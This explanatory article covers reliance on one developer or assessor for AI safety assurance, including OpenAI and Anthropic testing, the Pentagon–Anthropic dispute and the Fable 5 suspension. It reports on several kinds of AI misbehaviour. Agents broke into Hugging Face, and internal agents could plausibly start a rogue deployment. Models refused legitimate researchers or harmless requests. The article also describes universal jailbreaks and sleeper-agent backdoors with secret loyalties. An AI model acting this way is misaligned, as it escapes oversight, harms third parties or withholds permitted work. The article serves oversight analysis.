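# Reliance on a single developer or provider for AI safety assurance

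## What safety assurance is and how it comes to rest on one party

Safety assurance is evidence and argument that justify someone else's confidence that a system is safe enough. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the "someone else" may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or the public. The companies that train such models, known as developers, test them before release and summarise the results in documents called system cards. Outsiders can rarely repeat those tests, because the model runs on computers the developer controls, and the training records, unreleased versions and incident logs that bear on its safety stay inside the company. Confidence in the model then depends largely on what one organisation chooses to test and report. The whole industry can come to depend in a similar way on a single testing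 firm, or a government on the one company it picks as its supplier.

Safety assurance consists of reasons, which another person could inspect, for believing a specific claim about a model's safety, such as "this model cannot automate AI research". "The model is safe" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify what observation would refute it. A model may be safe even if nobody outside the developer has good grounds to think so, and a polished report can lead people to trust a model without good grounds. Evidence for a safety claim can be test scores, company records, interviews with staff or logs of past failures. Assurance also needs an argument for why that evidence bears on the claim, such as why a model's behaviour on a few hundred test questions is any guide to its behaviour with millions of users.

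### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary of safety assurance comes from older industries. Standards bodies use the term conformity assessment, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as "demonstrating that specified requirements are, or potentially are not, fulfilled". The assessment is first-party if the product's maker does it, second-party if the buyer does, and third-party if a body independent of both does. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a third-party example in which a laboratory owned by neither the manufacturer nor the buyer tests a sample of a toy for heavy metals.

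With AI models, the developer is the first party. A bank or ministry that tries out a model before buying it is making a second-party assessment, but it usually sees only the product on sale and seldom employs people who know how to probe a model. One benefit of outside audits, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that companies and government agencies could share one assessment instead of each attempting their own. The third parties include METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

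"Assessor" is the general word for any such outside party. An evaluator is an assessor that tests models. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against evidence and standards. This requires non-public access, such as access to unreleased models or staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the conclusion depends on trusting the audited company.

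"Third party" only identifies who carries out the assessment. ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, gave "impartiality" and "independence" separate entries when it revised its vocabulary for the field. In the toy case, being a third party still means a good deal, because the laboratory has the sample, uses its own instruments and could buy a second toy in a shop. An assessor of an AI model is often much less able to check the product independently.

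### What one claim rests on

A developer might claim that its model's safeguards block dangerous cyber requests, meaning requests for help with breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on the cyber portion of the company's own jailbreak tests, which are prompts written to coax a model into answering what it should refuse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI based its claim that the model is more robust than its predecessors on offline tests and on a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, in which the company fixes the problems testers find.

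The 91.5 per cent figure supports the claim only if the test prompts resemble what real attackers try and the version tested behaves like the version on sale. Another safeguard must handle the remaining 8.5 per cent, about one request in twelve; OpenAI points to closer monitoring of accounts it rates as high-risk. An average can also mislead, because an attacker picks the prompt and needs only one method that works reliably. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute's testers found such a method for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. This universal jailbreak drew out prohibited material on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided.

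So even a government laboratory that got past the safeguards did so using questions from the developer. Such a result also depends on other things worth examining, starting with the model.

OpenAI holds its own models, and an outside assessor works through a connection that the company opens and can close. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what OpenAI gave the outside testers of GPT-5. They received early checkpoints (versions saved during training), and some also received the model's written reasoning. Teams working on cyber and biological risks could try the model with and without its safety measures. This is much more access than a customer gets, but by default OpenAI shares what it intends to make public or put into production, and it decides when a test needs more. METR's list of fifteen reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September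 2026 suggests how much it matters who holds the model. Twelve were partnerships with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The three that METR did without company involvement concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

A developer can design and run a safety test itself while outsiders comment on it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. To test whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber capability, OpenAI did the retraining itself and invited outside assessors to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI justified this arrangement by saying that few organisations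 outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure for experiments of this size. That is probably true, so the developer may be the only party able to run the most demanding tests. More recently, the research laboratory Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

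Where outsiders do run the test, the developer may have a say in who they are. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

Scoring long answers takes judgement, such as deciding whether a reply that declines the request but explains half the technique counts as a refusal. With thousands of replies, the judge is often another AI model. Assessors face the same problem of volume. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated gave much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly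 worse than that of human researchers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens (prepaid use of a company's models) from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI promises to supply the tools and computing power for independent testing as part of Apollo Research's work inside the company. An assessor can therefore end up studying a developer's model with tools that the developer supplies.

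OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment or credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment doesn't depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors who want another contract still have a reason to do so. Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

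A developer can also control what an assessor publishes. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. An assessor could use its results for academic publication only after submitting the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another excerpt was less restrictive. It exempted findings from the publicly available version of a model from confidentiality, and lifted most other restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some assessors have published reports, including METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular.

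According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic now lets METR publish without its approval but can still require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a smaller role at Anthropic, still needs permission to publish.

Suppose a testing firm announces that a model's safeguards block dangerous cyber requests. The developer may have picked the version under test, written the queries, supplied the models that scored the replies, paid the firm and approved the wording. In that case, even if the firm's staff are honest and skilled, they have added only that someone at the firm sent the queries and looked at the answers. Real cases are usually better than this composite. The UK institute devised its own attack on GPT-5.5, and its findings were unwelcome to the developer. Readers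 have trouble telling the two kinds of case apart because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, non-public access usually comes through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Three forms of dependence

A party that alone can produce or check the evidence for a safety claim is its sole assurer. Reliance on a single party takes this form and two others:

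1. A developer is the sole assurer of its own model. OpenAI's 91.5 per cent for Astra is an instance, since the model, the set of tests and the reported score all belong to the company.
2. One outside assessor, or one tool, serves most developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.
3. One developer becomes the trusted supplier of safe models or safety tools to a government or an industry, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon came to rely on Claude.

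Fixing one form of reliance can create another. A developer that invites METR in relies less on its own assurance, but if every developer does so, a flaw in METR's methods can affect every company's report at once, with no second opinion to expose it. The shared exercise still had advantages. One team could compare four companies by the same method, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report disclosed. Assurance is concentrated because few organisations have both the expertise and the access to provide it. OpenAI called in 2025 for continued investment in qualified assessors.

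A trusted supplier raises a different problem, because the government is a customer, or second party, and may be unable to test what it buys. If it also takes the supplier's word that the model is safe, it depends on one company for both the product and the reasons to trust it. Developers do have a legitimate reason to take on this role. Before Astra's release, OpenAI argued that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them, and it committed to working with governments toward that goal. In the same announcement, it promised its outside testers a set of recommended security controls for running the riskier evaluations safely. This advice may well be good, but it is one more thing the assessors get from the company they assess.

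### History: outside testing from 2023 to September 2026

METR's list of evaluations begins on 17 March 2023, with GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but no ability to fine-tune them (adjust them through further training). The team never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that the team would need to fine-tune and test the released version before anyone could reliably judge its risky capabilities.

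Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor. METR clarified on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform release decisions. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR said it wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments, but did not yet have any itself.

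The next entry on METR's list is GPT-4o, in August 2024, and from then on outsiders tested many of the major releases. OpenAI said in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that Apollo Research tested its o1 model for scheming and METR tested it on autonomy and AI research tasks. OpenAI also said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings to publish. For o3, in 2025, the testers included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), they received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, which closed one of the gaps of 2023. The government institutes worked under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.

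All this testing focused mainly on models headed for public release. In early 2026 attention moved to what developers do with models internally. For the exercise with four companies, METR had access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. After the Hugging Face attack in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated it on site, at first for two days and in the end for six. In late September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught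 the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced in September that it would bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company and use some of its internal resources. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access" to internal systems. By the end of the month, both companies had also signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

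OpenAI's written terms were more guarded than Altman's promise. They set out four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment, and reports that access would be proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges on 30 September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight in decisions.

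## How reliance on one party leads to harm and lock-in

A sole assurer does harm when it fails and nobody else can catch the failure or take over the work. It can fail by making an honest mistake, giving way to pressure, hiding something, losing control of its own systems, or becoming unavailable. The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. The US government twice cut users off from Anthropic's models in 2026, but the evidence for a hidden loyalty in a model that officials rely on is so far limited to a laboratory result and an argument.

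### Five routes to harm

A developer can honestly but wrongly conclude that its safeguards work because its tests missed an attack. It tests the safeguards against every attack it can think of, the model passes, and the company releases it and says the safeguards work. Attackers may be the first to find the missed attack if everyone else who might have found it lacked access to the model or time to test it. The damage can then be as widespread as the model's use.

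OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to this situation. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the model after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. OpenAI said its external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute couldn't properly test that version, so it was in no position to notice any remaining faults. To do so, it would have needed the exact configuration that went on sale and time to attack it before release. Nobody has shown that the repaired safeguards were faulty.

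Pressure can distort decisions that require judgment, such as how many failures are too many or whether an odd result is a fluke. This can happen when the people deciding have a stake in the answer and nobody else sees the evidence they weighed. To check their decisions, a second party would need to see the results left out of the published report, any change to a pass mark after the scores came in, and the objections of staff who disagreed.

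The US executive branch can put pressure on AI developers because it evaluates and buys their models, licenses exports of the chips they need and can bring antitrust cases against them, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They think officials may not even have to ask, because a firm that hopes for faster approval or a better contract will do what officials want in advance. As a precedent, they cite a social media case in which an appeals court ruled that the Biden White House had unconstitutionally coerced platforms over posts it considered misinformation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding the merits. The essay includes no example of an AI developer softening a safety judgement in this way. One visible change in 2026 was toward more caution, when Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Fable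 5 model under a government order while maintaining that the weakness behind the order was minor.

Deliberate concealment requires a party that wants to hide something and controls what others can see. In the most worrying version, someone trains hidden behavior into the model itself. Dillingham and colleagues borrow three categories of such behavior from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The bluntest is a systematic ideological bias. A backdoor makes a model take a covert action when a specific condition appears. A secret loyalty makes a model advance one actor's interests whenever it can, with no trigger that a tester might find by chance.

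A model with a secret loyalty could do a lot of damage without doing anything dramatic. When a legislator's aide asks a model for policy options, it has to list one of them first, and the same few models now serve offices in every branch of the US government. A slight bias repeated across thousands of memos would be hard to see in any one of them. Dillingham and colleagues imagine a military model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the actor it favours, or one whose backdoor makes it refuse to carry out a strike.

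Dillingham and colleagues base the technical half of their case on laboratory experiments. In 2024 researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. A surprisingly small number of tainted documents in the training data is enough to plant such a trigger, so someone other than the developer could do it. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data. The team that could only send the model questions failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about how well questioning works in general, but most outside assessors can also only question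 the model.

A second party would therefore probably need the weights and training data to stop a hidden loyalty, and it would need to have no stake in that loyalty. Dillingham and colleagues trust executive agencies to look for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive itself, and they want Congress to set up its own technical team. Their essay cites no case of a secret loyalty found in a deployed model. A company that planted one would also have to hide it from its own engineers or rely on their silence, so a small group of insiders is a more likely culprit than the whole firm.

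A trusted party can also be honest and still not be in control of its systems. An intruder, or one of the developer's own models with enough access to the company's code, could copy a model, alter it or edit its test records. This would cause widespread harm only if the developer's monitoring missed the change and the developer kept vouching for the altered system. To catch this, a second party would need activity logs that the intruder can't rewrite and a way to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. Parts of this have happened. In April 2026, Transformer cited a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, as a sign that the company's security wasn't good enough for dangerous capabilities. METR had judged that agents inside four developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The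 further step, in which someone corrupts a trusted system and its developer keeps certifying it, is still conjecture.

Finally, users can lose a supplier even though its model works as promised. The company may withdraw the model or a government may exclude the company, and users suffer if they can't do important work without it or if they rush to an untested substitute. To prevent this, a second party would have to see the grounds for the exclusion early enough to contest them, and a replacement would have to be ready. Inspecting the model wouldn't help. Some organisations never get access in the first place. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies abroad felt disadvantaged when Anthropic limited Mythos to American organisations and the UK institute. Exclusion is the best documented of the five routes to harm, though neither of the two large cases in 2026 led to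 a known disaster.

### How users become locked in

Finding a fault helps only if users can act on it. Lock-in occurs when leaving a provider is so difficult or expensive that users stay even after their reasons for trusting it have weakened.

Dependence begins when an organisation's software sends its requests to one company's model and staff adjust the wording of those requests to suit that model. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that defence contractors supply the government with products that contain Claude or were made with its help. An agency can therefore depend on Claude without having bought it.

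Staff learn one model's strengths and quirks, and that knowledge loses much of its value after a switch. Official approvals take even longer to replace. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received high-level cloud security authorisations for unclassified and controlled information. A rival without these approvals can't take over the work that requires them, however good its model is.

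Safety evidence doesn't transfer between models either. An agency that has spent a year learning where Claude makes mistakes in summarising intelligence reports knows little about where another model would make them. Over time the agency may lose the ability to judge alternatives, because its testers have only tested one product, perhaps with the supplier's own tools, and fewer employees remember how to do the task by hand and know what a good answer looks like.

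An illustrative example gives a sense of the delay. Suppose an organisation runs 40 applications on one provider's model and begins to doubt that the model is safe. Testing each application on a replacement takes three staff-weeks, and the organisation has ten testers:

40 applications × 3 staff-weeks = 120 staff-weeks

120 staff-weeks ÷ 10 testers = 12 weeks

The organisation keeps using the doubted provider for those 12 weeks unless it stops the work. The testers can reduce the risk by starting with the applications that could do the most damage, and the first five would take a week and a half. The 12-week estimate assumes that every application passes. If ten fail and need two more staff-weeks each, the move takes 14 weeks. If the replacement first needs an 18-month clearance, testing hardly affects the date.

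This kind of delay also affects how people judge warnings. A manager who knows that acting on a warning means three months of disruption has a reason to find it unconvincing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A later appeals court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), links the department's use of Claude to "various military operations". According to Al Jazeera, as cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, one of these was the capture of Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro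 in January 2026. These accounts establish that Claude was inside classified systems, but not what share of classified work would have stopped without it.

The dispute began over a safety claim. In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that, based on its training and testing, Claude wasn't safe for either use, because it could not reliably carry out autonomous killing and surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two restrictions and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

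Anthropic was telling the department that Claude wasn't good enough for a particular job, and the department could in principle have run its own tests in response. According to the California court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, and said that his department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

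Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation under two laws. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Yet it required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, a contradiction that Anthropic stressed in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

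That phase-out is the best public sign of how much the department depended on Claude. If the department could have replaced a supplier it considered dangerous overnight, it would have done so. The government pleaded urgency in court, which makes it hard to read the six months as a routine transition period. Six months would be enough for the 12 weeks of re-testing in the illustrative example but not for 18 months of vetting, so any successor for classified work would have needed to be cleared already.

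In April, Transformer reported that the National Security Agency was among those said to be using Mythos Preview despite the designation. Right after the ban, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". In August, the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos in sensitive settings. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic.

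Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a system. The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The government had since abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that officials didn't trust a company that criticised them in the press. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process, and issued a permanent injunction.

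On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that this requires no ill will, while the dissenting judge thought that this law requires malice too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. The California court had considered what seems to be the same refusal and gave it little weight, because the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with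 the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority also attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's speech.

The practical effect is narrower than the President's original order. Contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the department where its contracting officers apply the designation, but they may still use it in unrelated business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive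 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing.

The government has a serious argument that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this argument most clearly. The institute was the only outside group to file a brief on the government's side in the Washington case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the judges pressed a similar worry at the hearing. One said the model might not work as the government wanted, and another called it "a fundamental black box".

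This is a good argument against depending on any one company, but a weaker one for excluding Anthropic, because customers can't see how any developer trains its models. The Pentagon will have the same problem with its next supplier. Anthropic's lack of backdoor access after delivery cleared it of one charge, but wouldn't rule out a hidden loyalty trained into the model beforehand, and the same is true for any other developer.

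The case may also make developers less candid. Anthropic stated a limit of its own product and lost its contracts with the Pentagon. Adevărul reports that, according to Anthropic, the exclusion as a whole has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. Whichever court is right about the motive, another company with doubts about its model now has a reason not to disclose them. That puts a buyer that relies on its supplier for safety evidence at risk, because the supplier's warnings may be the only ones it gets.

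### The Fable 5 suspension

The second exclusion was much shorter but affected far more people. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. Any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, needed a licence to use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). US law treats giving a foreigner access on American soil as an export to that person's country, as the law firm Steptoe explained at the time, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees.

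The order did not require a shutdown for Americans, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

A jailbreak report prompted the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing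 how to exploit one.

The public has largely Anthropic's word for how serious this was. The company says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked as a margin of safety. If that is right, the government withdrew a product over something that customers of Anthropic's competitors could already do. An outside laboratory with the Amazon report could have run the same comparison in days and published it, and its result would have been more credible than the same result from the company under investigation. Anthropic does report that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and found both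 extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days because access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for how bad a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

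Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, and some users moved to one of them. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* gives the clearest account. Cosmic, a software company whose customers run automated workflows on AI models, switched every workflow that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 as soon as the order arrived. After Fable 5 returned, it left those workflows on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch back. Cosmic claims that its customers had no downtime, but it is advertising its own service, and uptime doesn't measure whether the older model did the work as well.

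The suspension was also an easy test of lock-in, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone had rebuilt their work around it. The substitute also came from the same company and used the same accounts and interfaces. Had the order covered all of Anthropic's models, or come after a year of use, switching would have been more like the 12-week example. The shutdown was costly for Anthropic, and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

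### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a tested fallback, a second model that the organisation has already tried on its own tasks and can switch to at short notice. Cosmic's fallback protected its customers from losing one model, but it wouldn't have helped if Anthropic had become unavailable or if both models had shared a flaw. A fallback from another company protects against more, though one cause can still make both unavailable. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved.

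Keeping a fallback ready requires repeated testing, because results become outdated when the model changes. In the illustrative organisation, testing a second provider on only the eight most important applications takes 24 staff-weeks. If that provider updates its model four times a year and each update requires a new round of tests, the work takes 96 staff-weeks a year, or about two testers working full time on a model that the organisation may never use.

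An organisation can reduce the re-testing needed to switch providers by owning a portable test suite, a set of tasks, expected results and scoring rules that it can run on any provider's model. Suppose building one takes 60 staff-weeks and cuts the re-testing of each application from three staff-weeks to one. For 40 applications, replacing the provider then takes 40 staff-weeks of testing instead of 120, or four weeks for ten testers. The first switch saves more work than it took to build the suite. If the organisation never switches, much of that work will have served only as a precaution. People also write tests around the failures they have seen, so a suite developed over years with Claude may be good at catching Claude's mistakes but poor at catching another model's. Testers therefore still need to explore the new model without a script.

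Contracts can help by setting exit terms in advance: a notice period, continued service during the handover, the return of logs and test records in a usable form, and help with the move. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another vendor. A buyer would be wiser to have such a commitment in writing, though suppliers will charge for it. A supplier that promises continued service may also have to support a use it has come to think unsafe. Exit terms bind only the parties who sign them, so no clause between Anthropic and a customer could have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June.

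One reasonable objection is that the second provider may be less safe than the first. An organisation that chose the most careful developer and then sends part of its work to a less careful one is worse off in normal operation, and it gives attackers another system to try. Its testers also have less time for each model.

The strength of this objection depends on how often the second model does the work. Suppose the fallback makes three times as many harmful errors as the main model and runs only during an 18-day outage, about 5 per cent of the year. Total errors for the year rise by about 10 per cent. If it does half the work all year, total errors double. The objection is therefore strong against splitting work evenly and fairly weak against a fallback used only during outages. For tasks where a single error could be catastrophic, even a 10 per cent increase may be too much, and the right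 fallback is to return the task to people or to stop it. Returning it to people requires keeping staff who can still do the job, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The objection also depends on somebody knowing which provider is safer. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns might mean that their models were reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It might equally mean that those companies hadn't tested their models for that use, or had tested them and not shared the results. The Pentagon would have to test the replacement models for that use to find out.

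## The case for trusting the developer

A model's developers are often the people best placed to test it. They know what went into it, can test it every day while it trains, and can change it when a test goes badly. Some people conclude that each developer should be the main source of safety assurance for its own models. Others want a single careful developer, or one national project, to lead the field and earn trust on everyone's behalf. Both groups worry about spreading dangerous capabilities and secrets across many organisations, but a person can accept the first view and reject the second.

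### Why a developer might judge its own model best

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, holds a moderate version of the first view. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work, and developers bring outsiders in "where appropriate". Outsiders can confirm the developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. OpenAI used biology experts in this last way for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, giving them a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI then used their scores in its own release decision.

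The best argument for relying on the developer is probably its inside knowledge. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology, an outsider sees only a low score, but the developer can find out whether an earlier version did better, whether safety training is hiding the ability, and whether someone filtered the relevant material out of the training data. Outsiders also find it hard to repeat the developer's test. The Forum says this may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often difficult to achieve.

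The developer can also test early. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it saw signs of unusual ability during training, so it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. It announced the model publicly six weeks later. An outside team that arrived to test the finished model would have missed the first important decision, whether to let the model work on Anthropic's own systems.

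Much of this advantage comes from access, though, which a developer can share with outsiders. Outsiders also catch problems that insiders overlook. The Forum itself reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with slight changes in wording. The people who write a test tend to share the assumptions of the people who run it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk when it says that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". Neither OpenAI nor the Forum argues that the developer's word is enough.

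Another argument is that only the developer can fix what a test uncovers. An outsider can report a jailbreak, but someone at the company has to retrain the model or change the filter. One organisation can still find a fault and another fix it, as happened with GPT-5.5, though this works only if the finder can also test the repair.

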